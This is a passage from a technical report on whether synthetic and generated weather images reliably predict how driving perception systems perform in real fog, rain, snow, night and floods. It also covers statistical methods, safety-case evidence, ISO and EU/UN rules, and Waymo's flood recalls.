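In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) applied 15 common filters to Cityscapes driving photographs and compared segmentation scores on them with scores on ACDC, a set of driving photographs taken in real adverse conditions. The average score over all 15 filters had a correlation of 0.759 with the ACDC scores. The correlation was 0.867 between snow filters and real snow, but only 0.349 between fog filters and real fog. A frost filter, which overlays a picture of ice,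 predicted scores in real fog better, at 0.680.

The match for night was worst, at 0.270. The team used the brightness filter to stand in for darkness, which is strange because the standard version makes pictures lighter. They conclude that researchers no longer need to collect real images to compare robustness. That conclusion is too strong, because the average of 0.759 is slightly below what clear photographs alone achieved for fog in Loiseau's study, and the comparison includes no clear-weather baseline. Results for fog filters also differ between the two studies, at 0.70 in one and 0.349 in the other. The studies used different collections of networks, and a correlation from one collection may not hold for another.

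Taori's tests also show why images found by searching for failures aren't a fair basis for ranking systems. One test set, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The set was hard mainly for ResNet-50 and weaker networks. Fog images chosen because one detector failed on them would have the same flaw.

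### When WEDGE and DAWN disagree

The results for WEDGE, the DALL-E 2 dataset described earlier, suggest the opposite of Loiseau's. Marathe and colleagues scored three detectors trained on COCO on both WEDGE and the real photographs in DAWN, before any training on WEDGE. The paper doesn't discuss how the detectors rank on each dataset, but its results allow the comparison. The last two columns are averages over the four classes that both datasets label (cars, people, buses and trucks).

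| Detector (Faster R-CNN) | DAWN mAP | WEDGE mAP | DAWN, shared classes | WEDGE, shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, low resolution | 19.70 | 25.15 | 27.42 | 31.44 |
| MobileNet | 31.26 | 27.22 | 41.06 | 34.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.20 | 22.78 | 58.05 | 28.47 |

ResNet-50 is by far the best detector on the real images and the worst on the generated WEDGE images. Someone choosing by WEDGE score would have picked the ordinary MobileNet version, which scores 15 points lower than ResNet-50 in real weather.

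Differences in the class lists explain part of the low WEDGE scores. The DAWN figure also covers motorcycles and bicycles, while the WEDGE figure includes vans, a class that COCO doesn't have, so all three detectors scored zero on it. But ResNet-50 still comes last when only the shared classes count. Scores on the real images span 31 points, while scores on the generated images span less than 6, so WEDGE hardly separates a weak detector from a strong one.

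The low-resolution MobileNet did better on WEDGE than on DAWN, while ResNet-50 lost half its score. The most likely cause is the quality of DALL-E 2's images. Their malformed objects and people could reduce accuracy more for a detector that depends on fine detail than for one that processes a shrunken, blurry version of the picture. A tester could check this by shrinking the WEDGE images before giving them to ResNet-50.

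Hand labelling may have contributed, because the annotators marked even blurred lights as vehicles. But the labels must have some value, because all three detectors scored much higher on WEDGE after training on it, and their ranking matched the one on DAWN, with ResNet-50 first on both. The matching ranking doesn't make the test valid, since a tester wants to know how a detector handles unfamiliar weather before it has trained on images in the test's style.

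With only three detectors, the one that did best on real images would also come last on WEDGE one time in three if WEDGE scores were random. The test splits were small too, with about 100 DAWN images and 134 WEDGE images, although the detectors ranked in the same order on all 1,000 DAWN images. The result is a warning about free generation with an old model, but it is much weaker evidence than Loiseau's 40 networks. Loiseau's images also used layouts from real streets and labels that people had drawn on real photographs, so the generator had fewer ways to go wrong.

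*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that, in tests on synthetic fog, training on a mixture of fog densities gave comparable detection with 25% less data. On real fog, the detector trained on mixed densities did slightly worse than one trained on a single density, and a detector trained without fog did slightly better than both. These differences were small, but the synthetic results alone gave no sign of them.

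### Level and individual failures

Synthetic scores can rank networks well and still be offset from real scores, and FrozenDrive's regenerated clear scenes showed how large the offset can be. With real scores for enough other networks, a tester can fit a line that converts synthetic scores to real ones. The line removes the offset but leaves considerable error. If real mIoU has a standard deviation of 8 points across networks and a correlation of 0.85 with synthetic mIoU, the typical error of a converted score is 8 × √(1 − 0.85²) = 4.2 points. The 95% range is then about 8 points either way, which is wide enough to cover the difference between a good network and a mediocre one.

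Comparing levels also requires real and synthetic fog of the same density, and real fog images rarely come with a measured visibility. *FogDrive* (2026) lists the main collections of real fog images. Foggy Driving has only 101 images, and ACDC's fog images have no calibrated fog levels. If a detector does better in ACDC's fog than in generated fog with 50 metres of visibility, the generated fog may be unrealistic, or the real fog may have been thinner.

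Individual failures are even harder to compare, because the real and generated scenes have to match. ACDC includes paired drives in clear and bad weather, so a tester could edit a clear photograph to show fog and compare the system's errors on the edited image with its errors on the real foggy photograph of the same place. The traffic differs between the two drives, so the comparison works best for fixed things such as kerbs, signs and buildings.

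*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* reports that YOLO11s failed in fog and darkness while the two weaker detectors passed, a prediction that such a test could check. Such reversals were rare. Among 4,201 settings, YOLO11s passed and Faster R-CNN failed at 769, while the opposite happened at only 28. If those 28 reversals also occur in real weather, the synthetic test has found YOLO11s failures that clear-weather scores would never reveal. The editing formula could also have produced them, and ACDC can't settle this because it has no fog at night. The study does not establish whether its results hold in natural weather on a new route.

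### Combining a few real tests with many synthetic ones

A tester who has some real images of a condition doesn't have to choose between the two kinds. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use synthetic results to sharpen an estimate that rests on real ones. They need n scenes with both a real and a synthetic result, and k more scenes with only a synthetic result. The estimate is

real average on the n scenes + β × (synthetic average on the k scenes − synthetic average on the n scenes)

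Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in 100 real foggy scenes and 25% in synthetic versions of the same scenes. In 2,000 further synthetic scenes, it misses 30%. The 100 scenes seem to have been easier than usual, so the estimate of the real miss rate should be above 20%. The overall level of the synthetic scores doesn't affect this estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between the two synthetic averages.

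The coefficient β and the gain in precision both depend on ρ, the correlation between real and synthetic results across scenes. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ²k/(k + n). If ρ is 0.5, β is about 0.4 here, the estimate is 22%, and its standard error falls from 4.0 points to 3.5. If ρ were 0.9, the standard error would be 1.9 points.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on NVIDIA's driving data with a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They estimated the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, and 138 paired drives plus 781 simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives would have. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9. A correlation that high is easier to reach for the distance between cars in a reconstructed drive than for missed pedestrians in generated fog. In a test with a four-legged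 robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulations barely improved the estimate.

Loiseau's 0.85 measures agreement across networks, each averaged over hundreds of images. This method needs agreement across scenes for one network, so the 0.85 can't be used as ρ. A generator's images could rank networks well and still be useless here. The method also assumes that both groups of scenes are random samples of the same driving, and it estimates only averages, not worst cases.

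Two related methods still need real examples, but even fewer of them. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) derives limits on a model's true error from a few labelled real samples and many synthetic ones, though its experiments use simulated and tabular data. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) combines 15 real images per class with 1,000 generated ones to produce a short list of possible classes for each image, meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The method worked even for Siberian huskies, whose generated pictures differed a lot from real ones.

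### ObsDriveBench as a real-weather yardstick

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real bad-weather recordings to test driving models that read images and text. It has about 1,300 test frames from K-Radar, a dataset recorded with cameras, lidar and radar in fog, rain, sleet and snow as well as normal weather. Its more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions cover how well each sensor can observe an object, where things are, and what the car should do.

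The models were much better at choosing a cautious action than at explaining the choice. Most picked the safe fallback action more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 99.8% of cases, but it judged the safety of a proposed path correctly in only 72.3% and scored 54.7% on identifying what the sensors could observe. A synthetic test that scores only the decision to slow down would miss this weakness.

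Yan and colleagues report a clear drop in scores from normal to bad weather, but their figures are mixed. On questions about how observable an object was, GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather, 37.8% in fog and 53.6% in sleet. Real weather doesn't always lower scores, so a synthetic test in which every condition lowers them may overstate the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead also deserves some caution, because the team used that model to refine the labels and questions before people checked them.

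The paper also includes a small comparison of synthetic and real weather. The team trained its own model, ObsDrive, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested both models on other datasets. ObsDrive scored 0.3 to 2.4 points higher in all 16 comparisons with artificial darkness, fog, rain and snow. In real rain, with the camera alone, it scored 1.6 points lower (54.3% against 55.9%). In real darkness it scored 0.3 points higher. The synthetic and real tests used different questions and the margins are small, so these results only hint that the models' ranking in synthetic rain may not hold in real rain.

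For a stricter comparison, testers could edit the camera images in K-Radar's normal-weather frames to show fog or snow, then ask models the same kinds of question about them as about the real foggy and snowy frames. If the models rank in the same order on both sets and lose about as many points relative to normal weather, the edits are a fair substitute on this task. K-Radar also labels objects with 3D boxes, so testers could score ordinary object detectors on the same frames.

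### From rain to tornadoes

All of these checks need real images of the condition, but prompted images are most useful for conditions with few real images. A tester who has thousands of real rain images can compare generated rain with them, but has less need of generated rain. The same comparison is almost impossible for tornadoes. Loiseau and colleagues generated images of flooded streets and burning buildings, and a strong network's results on them looked better than those of two weak networks. The researchers had no set of real images of such scenes to check the scores against.

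The argument for extending the results to scenes such as tornadoes is that scores on generated images still predicted real performance as conditions moved further from clear daylight. From fog to night, clear-weather scores became much less predictive, while the correlation for Stable Diffusion 1.5 images stayed between 0.77 and 0.86. If that pattern continued, a tornado would be no harder to imitate than night.

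But night is far from clear daylight only for the segmentation network. The generator was trained on huge numbers of night photographs and comparatively few of tornadoes over a street. The quality of its images depends on how many examples of the condition were in its training data, and all four ACDC conditions are common in photographs. The tornadoes and hurricanes in WEDGE suggest that quality can drop sharply when examples are scarce. Newer generators draw them better, but an image with a convincing funnel cloud could still show the wrong amount of dust in front of a pedestrian.

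*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) gives a formal method for estimating performance in a condition with no real data. The tester measures the gap between real and synthetic scores in conditions where both exist, then uses those gaps to put an interval around the synthetic score for the new condition. Suppose the real miss rate was 3 percentage points higher than the synthetic one in fog, 2 lower in rain, 5 higher in snow and 8 higher at night. If the synthetic miss rate for tornadoes is 30%, the lowest and highest gaps give an interval of 28% to 38% for the real rate.

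The confidence we can place in that interval depends on how many conditions it is based on. In the simplest version of the method, a finite interval based on T conditions has a guaranteed coverage of at most (T − 1)/(T + 1). Four conditions therefore give at most 60%, and a 90% interval would need at least 19. Splitting fog into light, moderate and dense would raise the count, but the tester would learn little about new kinds of weather from three kinds of fog.

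The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which here means that the tornado's gap is as likely as any other to be the largest or the smallest. But it will probably be the largest, because the generator was trained on so few tornadoes. Tan and Zrnic have a version that gives more weight to similar conditions and lowers the guarantee according to how far exchangeability fails. Measuring that failure for a tornado would require the missing real data.

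Several kinds of evidence would narrow the problem:

- Blind predictions for conditions that are rare but photographed. DAWN contains real sandstorms. A tester could generate sandstorms, publish the expected ranking and miss rates, and only then score the detectors on the real images. Wildfire smoke and lorry spray would be good further cases.
- The size of the gap against the rarity of the condition. If it grows steadily from rain to fog to sandstorms, the tornado estimate needs a much wider margin. If it stays flat, extending the results becomes more reasonable.
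- Separate tests of the parts. A tornado brings darkness, dust, heavy rain and flying debris. Real data can check the first three, though not their combination. If a detector fails in the generated tornado mainly because the scene is dark and dusty, those checks are relevant. If it fails because of the debris, they aren't.
- Staged conditions. A flooded test track, a smoke machine or a sprinkler rig produces real sensor readings with known objects in place, although on a small scale.
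- A handful of real images. Suppose the synthetic miss rate is 10% and the tester finds 30 real dashcam frames, from different videos, with a pedestrian in each. If the true rate were 10%, eight or more misses would occur less than 1% of the time, so that result would discredit the synthetic figure. Three misses would be consistent with it, but also with any true rate from about 2% to 27%.

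## Using the results as safety evidence

A company that wants to run driverless cars has to persuade itself, and usually a regulator, that they are safe enough. It sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). A claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk in the fog its maker lets it drive in. The argument splits this into smaller claims: the car detects when visibility falls below its limit, it detects pedestrians early enough to stop when visibility is above the limit, and it can pull over safely if the fog thickens. Prompted images can provide some evidence for the first two, but almost none for the third.

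### Claims that a prompted test can support

Test results can most easily show that a weakness exists. If the detector finds a cyclist in the unchanged copy of a photograph but misses her in a valid foggy edit, the miss is worth investigating. If the generator turns out to have caused it, the team has lost some time but put nobody in danger. A test without failures is much weaker evidence of safety, because the fog may have been too thin or the tester may never have prompted the condition that matters.

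A prompted test can also support the claim that one software version is more robust than another. The correlation evidence makes that claim reasonable for large differences in common weather, but not for small differences or for a single class such as cyclists. A mistake could put the worse version on the road, so the team should confirm the result on real recordings before release.

The results can also justify excluding a condition from the operational design domain. This takes far less evidence than adding one, because a company that wrongly stops service in manageable fog only loses fares and inconveniences riders, while wrongly adding a condition puts people at risk.

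An exclusion also has to work in practice, so either the operator must predict the condition and keep the cars away, or the car must recognise it and stop somewhere safe. Prompted images can help test whether the car recognises the condition. For example, the tester can generate fog with visibility above and below a 100-metre limit and count how often the system raises a warning in each case.

### Why a score is not a rate of harm per mile

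Suppose a fleet drives a million miles, and ten pedestrians step in front of its cars in dense fog. The detector misses 10% of pedestrians in single images, and the camera records 30 frames of each approach. If the misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing someone in all 30 would be 0.1³⁰, or practically zero. If the detector missed the same people in every frame, it would miss one of the ten in all 30 frames. The same 10% miss rate could therefore mean almost no missed pedestrians per million miles, or one.

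If the camera system misses a pedestrian, she may still be unharmed, because the lidar may detect her or the car may be going slowly enough for her to step back. Image tests don't measure these factors, and the number of pedestrians who step into the road has to come from driving records.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) counts a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. To judge its own rate, the company would therefore also need to know how often human drivers crash in similar fog. The regulation requires manufacturers to report safety-related events every year, per hour of operation or per kilometre driven. Those reports are a much better source for a rate of harm than any set of images.

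### What the ISO standards cover

Functional safety standards for cars cover faults, such as a broken sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that can occur without a fault, such as a working camera failing to show a pedestrian when it faces a low sun. The EU regulation has a similar category, operational safety, which includes missed detections and disturbances from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.

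In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is one that sets off hazardous behaviour. Engineers look for unknown triggering conditions and then try to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Prompted images are well suited to this search because they are cheap to make and varied. But the tester would have to show that the weather caused the failure by comparing the result with that from an unchanged copy of the image, and preferably by repeating the failure on a test track or in real recordings. If the images come from an unversioned commercial model, the provider may replace it before the team can repeat the scene with only the fog changed.

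ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI systems installed in production vehicles. It deals with unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", which would include a detector failing to report a cyclist. It also describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of no unreasonable risk.

The ISO document doesn't cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, which seems to exclude an image generator in a data centre, but ISO allows its use as a reference for such tools where no specific guidance exists. The detector is in scope. A manufacturer that used generated fog as evidence about the detector would reasonably have to show that the fog represents the operational design domain and that the labels are correct. A commercial provider may not disclose which weather photographs its model was trained on, or whether they changed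 between versions. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026, so this guidance may change.

ISO also has guidelines for qualifying whole virtual test environments. They exclude the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor models, so a tester would still need separate evidence that generated images resemble what the camera would record.

### What EU law requires of simulation tools

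The EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles has the most detailed requirements. It lists heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras among its examples of critical conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated parking in March 2026 but left the requirements for simulation tools unchanged.

Approval can't rest on simulation alone. The approval authority must also conduct or witness physical tests. A manufacturer that uses simulation must document the tools in a "simulation handbook". The first column of the table below summarises some of the requirements, and the other two apply them to prompted images.

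| Requirement | What a prompted generator would have to show | Where an unversioned commercial model would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Store every tool version used for certification data | Saved model weights, prompts and settings | The provider can replace or withdraw the model |
| Trace each output to its setup | A log that links every image to a model version, prompt and seed | The name may stay the same when the model changes |
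| Measure the variance of random models and be able to rerun them exactly | Scores over many seeds, and the same image from the same seed | The service may not accept a seed |
| Justify the tolerance for differences between simulated and real results | Scores for the same systems on real and generated images | A comparison made last month may describe a different model |
| Explain the confidence placed in outside suppliers | Checks on the images and information from the developer | Training data and hidden prompt changes may be secret |
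| Find the settings that affect the results most | Tests that change wording, guidance and severity one at a time | The user may control little except the wording |
| Estimate uncertainty and add safety margins | An interval that covers source photographs, seeds and generators | Model changes add an error that nobody has measured |

A manufacturer that has saved every image it generated with a commercial model might argue that the images are an ordinary dataset and that the rule on rerunning random models doesn't apply. An authority could reasonably reply that the generator is still part of the toolchain. It would be safer for them to agree on this before the test.

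A team that runs an open model itself still has to compare the results with real weather. The assessment is supposed to define the range of uses for which the tool is credible. A team that has checked a generator only against real fog, rain, snow and night would have no basis for a claim about sandstorms.

### The UN regulation

The United Nations has drafted rules that would apply in many more countries. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers' test environments, including virtual tools, will have to meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers will also need a safety management system that auditors check. Draft Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use UN vehicle approvals, and a parallel global technical regulation is for countries that don't, such as the United States.

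Regulation No. 185 is not in force as of early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30. The draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer that uses a prompted fog test would therefore have to justify its own pass mark.

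Authorities may also run their own tests to confirm the safety case. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to explain one paragraph of the draft, allows virtual tests for this purpose, but they should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. For a prompted generator, someone would have to document which conditions and severities it can reproduce. If the provider then changed the model without notice, that description might no longer be accurate.

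According to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, experts were discussing further work on credibility and testing for a second phase of the rules in October 2026. The documents also describe plans by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to update its voluntary guidance, possibly with chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until July 2027.

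### How Waymo validates its cars for bad weather

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a four-step method, with snow as the main example. Waymo first studies a weather condition on real roads. It had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It then develops hardware and software for the condition, including heated sensors and models that distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road.

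The third step combines real driving, closed-course tests and simulation. On a closed course, Waymo can make a car lose traction on ice. In simulation, Waymo can keep testing after the snow has melted and try rare events, such as the early 2025 snowfall in New Orleans. In the last step, Waymo expands the service with guidelines on when cars may operate in local conditions.

Prompted scenes would fit into the third step, between real driving and the decision about when to operate. Waymo's account gives no pass marks for any step and no measure of how well simulated snow matches real snow, so outsiders can't tell how much the simulation contributed to any decision.

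### The flood recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, in effect narrowing the operational design domain. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

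Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The car had detected the water, but it may have misjudged the depth, or the planning software may have let it continue despite the warning. NHTSA says the software may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, but doesn't identify which part of the software was responsible. By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo cars that entered freeway construction zones, lists failure to recognise the zone as one of the possible causes.

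A test that scored only whether the system detected water would have counted the San Antonio car's response as a success. Finding this behaviour takes a closed-loop test with a rule for when the car must stop, and that rule would depend on depth. A prompt such as "thirty centimetres of flood water" can't set the depth reliably, because brown water looks much the same at 10 centimetres as at 60. The tester would have to estimate the depth from kerbs and the wheels of parked cars, or use a simulator that sets it exactly.

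### The San Francisco stoppages

On November 18, 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One car blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause.

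These reports don't establish why each car stopped. A car may have been working as intended if it stopped in front of deep water, even if it blocked the road, but breaking down in the water is a different problem. The events show that reducing the fleet before a storm may not be enough, because the remaining cars can still encounter flooded streets. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo paused Bay Area service on November 23, before the next storm and unusually high tides arrived.

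Waymo's World Model demonstrations include a generated flood, but the published accounts of the April and November events don't reveal whether the company had tested similar situations with generated scenes. The events therefore aren't evidence for or against such tests.

### An example test record

For each test, a safety case needs a short record that a reviewer can check. The record below is an invented example. Each of its 300 source photographs comes from a different drive and shows one pedestrian within 30 metres.

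| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Perception release 8.2 finds fewer pedestrians in dense daytime fog than in clear air |
| Condition | Even fog, visibility 40–60 m, daylight, dry road |
| Prompt | "Add even fog so that objects 50 metres away are barely visible. Keep every vehicle, person and sign where it is. Add and remove nothing." |
| Generator version | Open image editor 2.1, run locally; weights and images saved with checksums; seeds 1–300; 40 denoising rounds; text scale 6, image scale 1.3 |
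| Acceptance rate | 240 of 300 (80%). Rejected: 33 with changed objects, 18 with fog outside the range, 9 with a shifted layout. Two people checked all 60 and found no valid images among them |
| Label audit | Random sample of 100 accepted images; no pedestrian missing or moved; upper limit about 3% |
| Score with interval | Found 228 of 240 in unchanged copies (95%) and 192 of 240 in fog (80%). Lost 40, gained 4. Drop of 15 points, 95% interval 10 to 20. False alarms: 12 in copies, 15 in fog |
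| Real-data check | 40 real fog frames from different drives, visibility about 40–80 m, one pedestrian within 30 m in each; found 31 (78%, interval 62% to 89%) |
| Decision taken | Exclude fog with visibility below 100 m; repeat the test on a closed course |
| Not claimed | Any rate of missed pedestrians or injuries per mile |
| Repeat when | The perception software, camera or visibility limit changes |

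Some of the generated images may be damaged despite the label audit, but if 3% of the pedestrians had vanished, that would explain only about 3 of the 15 percentage points. The results on real frames are consistent with those on generated ones. With only 40 real frames, the true figure could be nearer 65% or 85%, but either would be low enough to justify the exclusion. The team set the limit at 100 metres rather than 60 because it has no generated results between those distances and few real ones.

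The team would need stronger evidence to lift the exclusion. To be 95% confident that the system finds at least 95% of such pedestrians in real fog, they would need 59 independent real frames with no misses.
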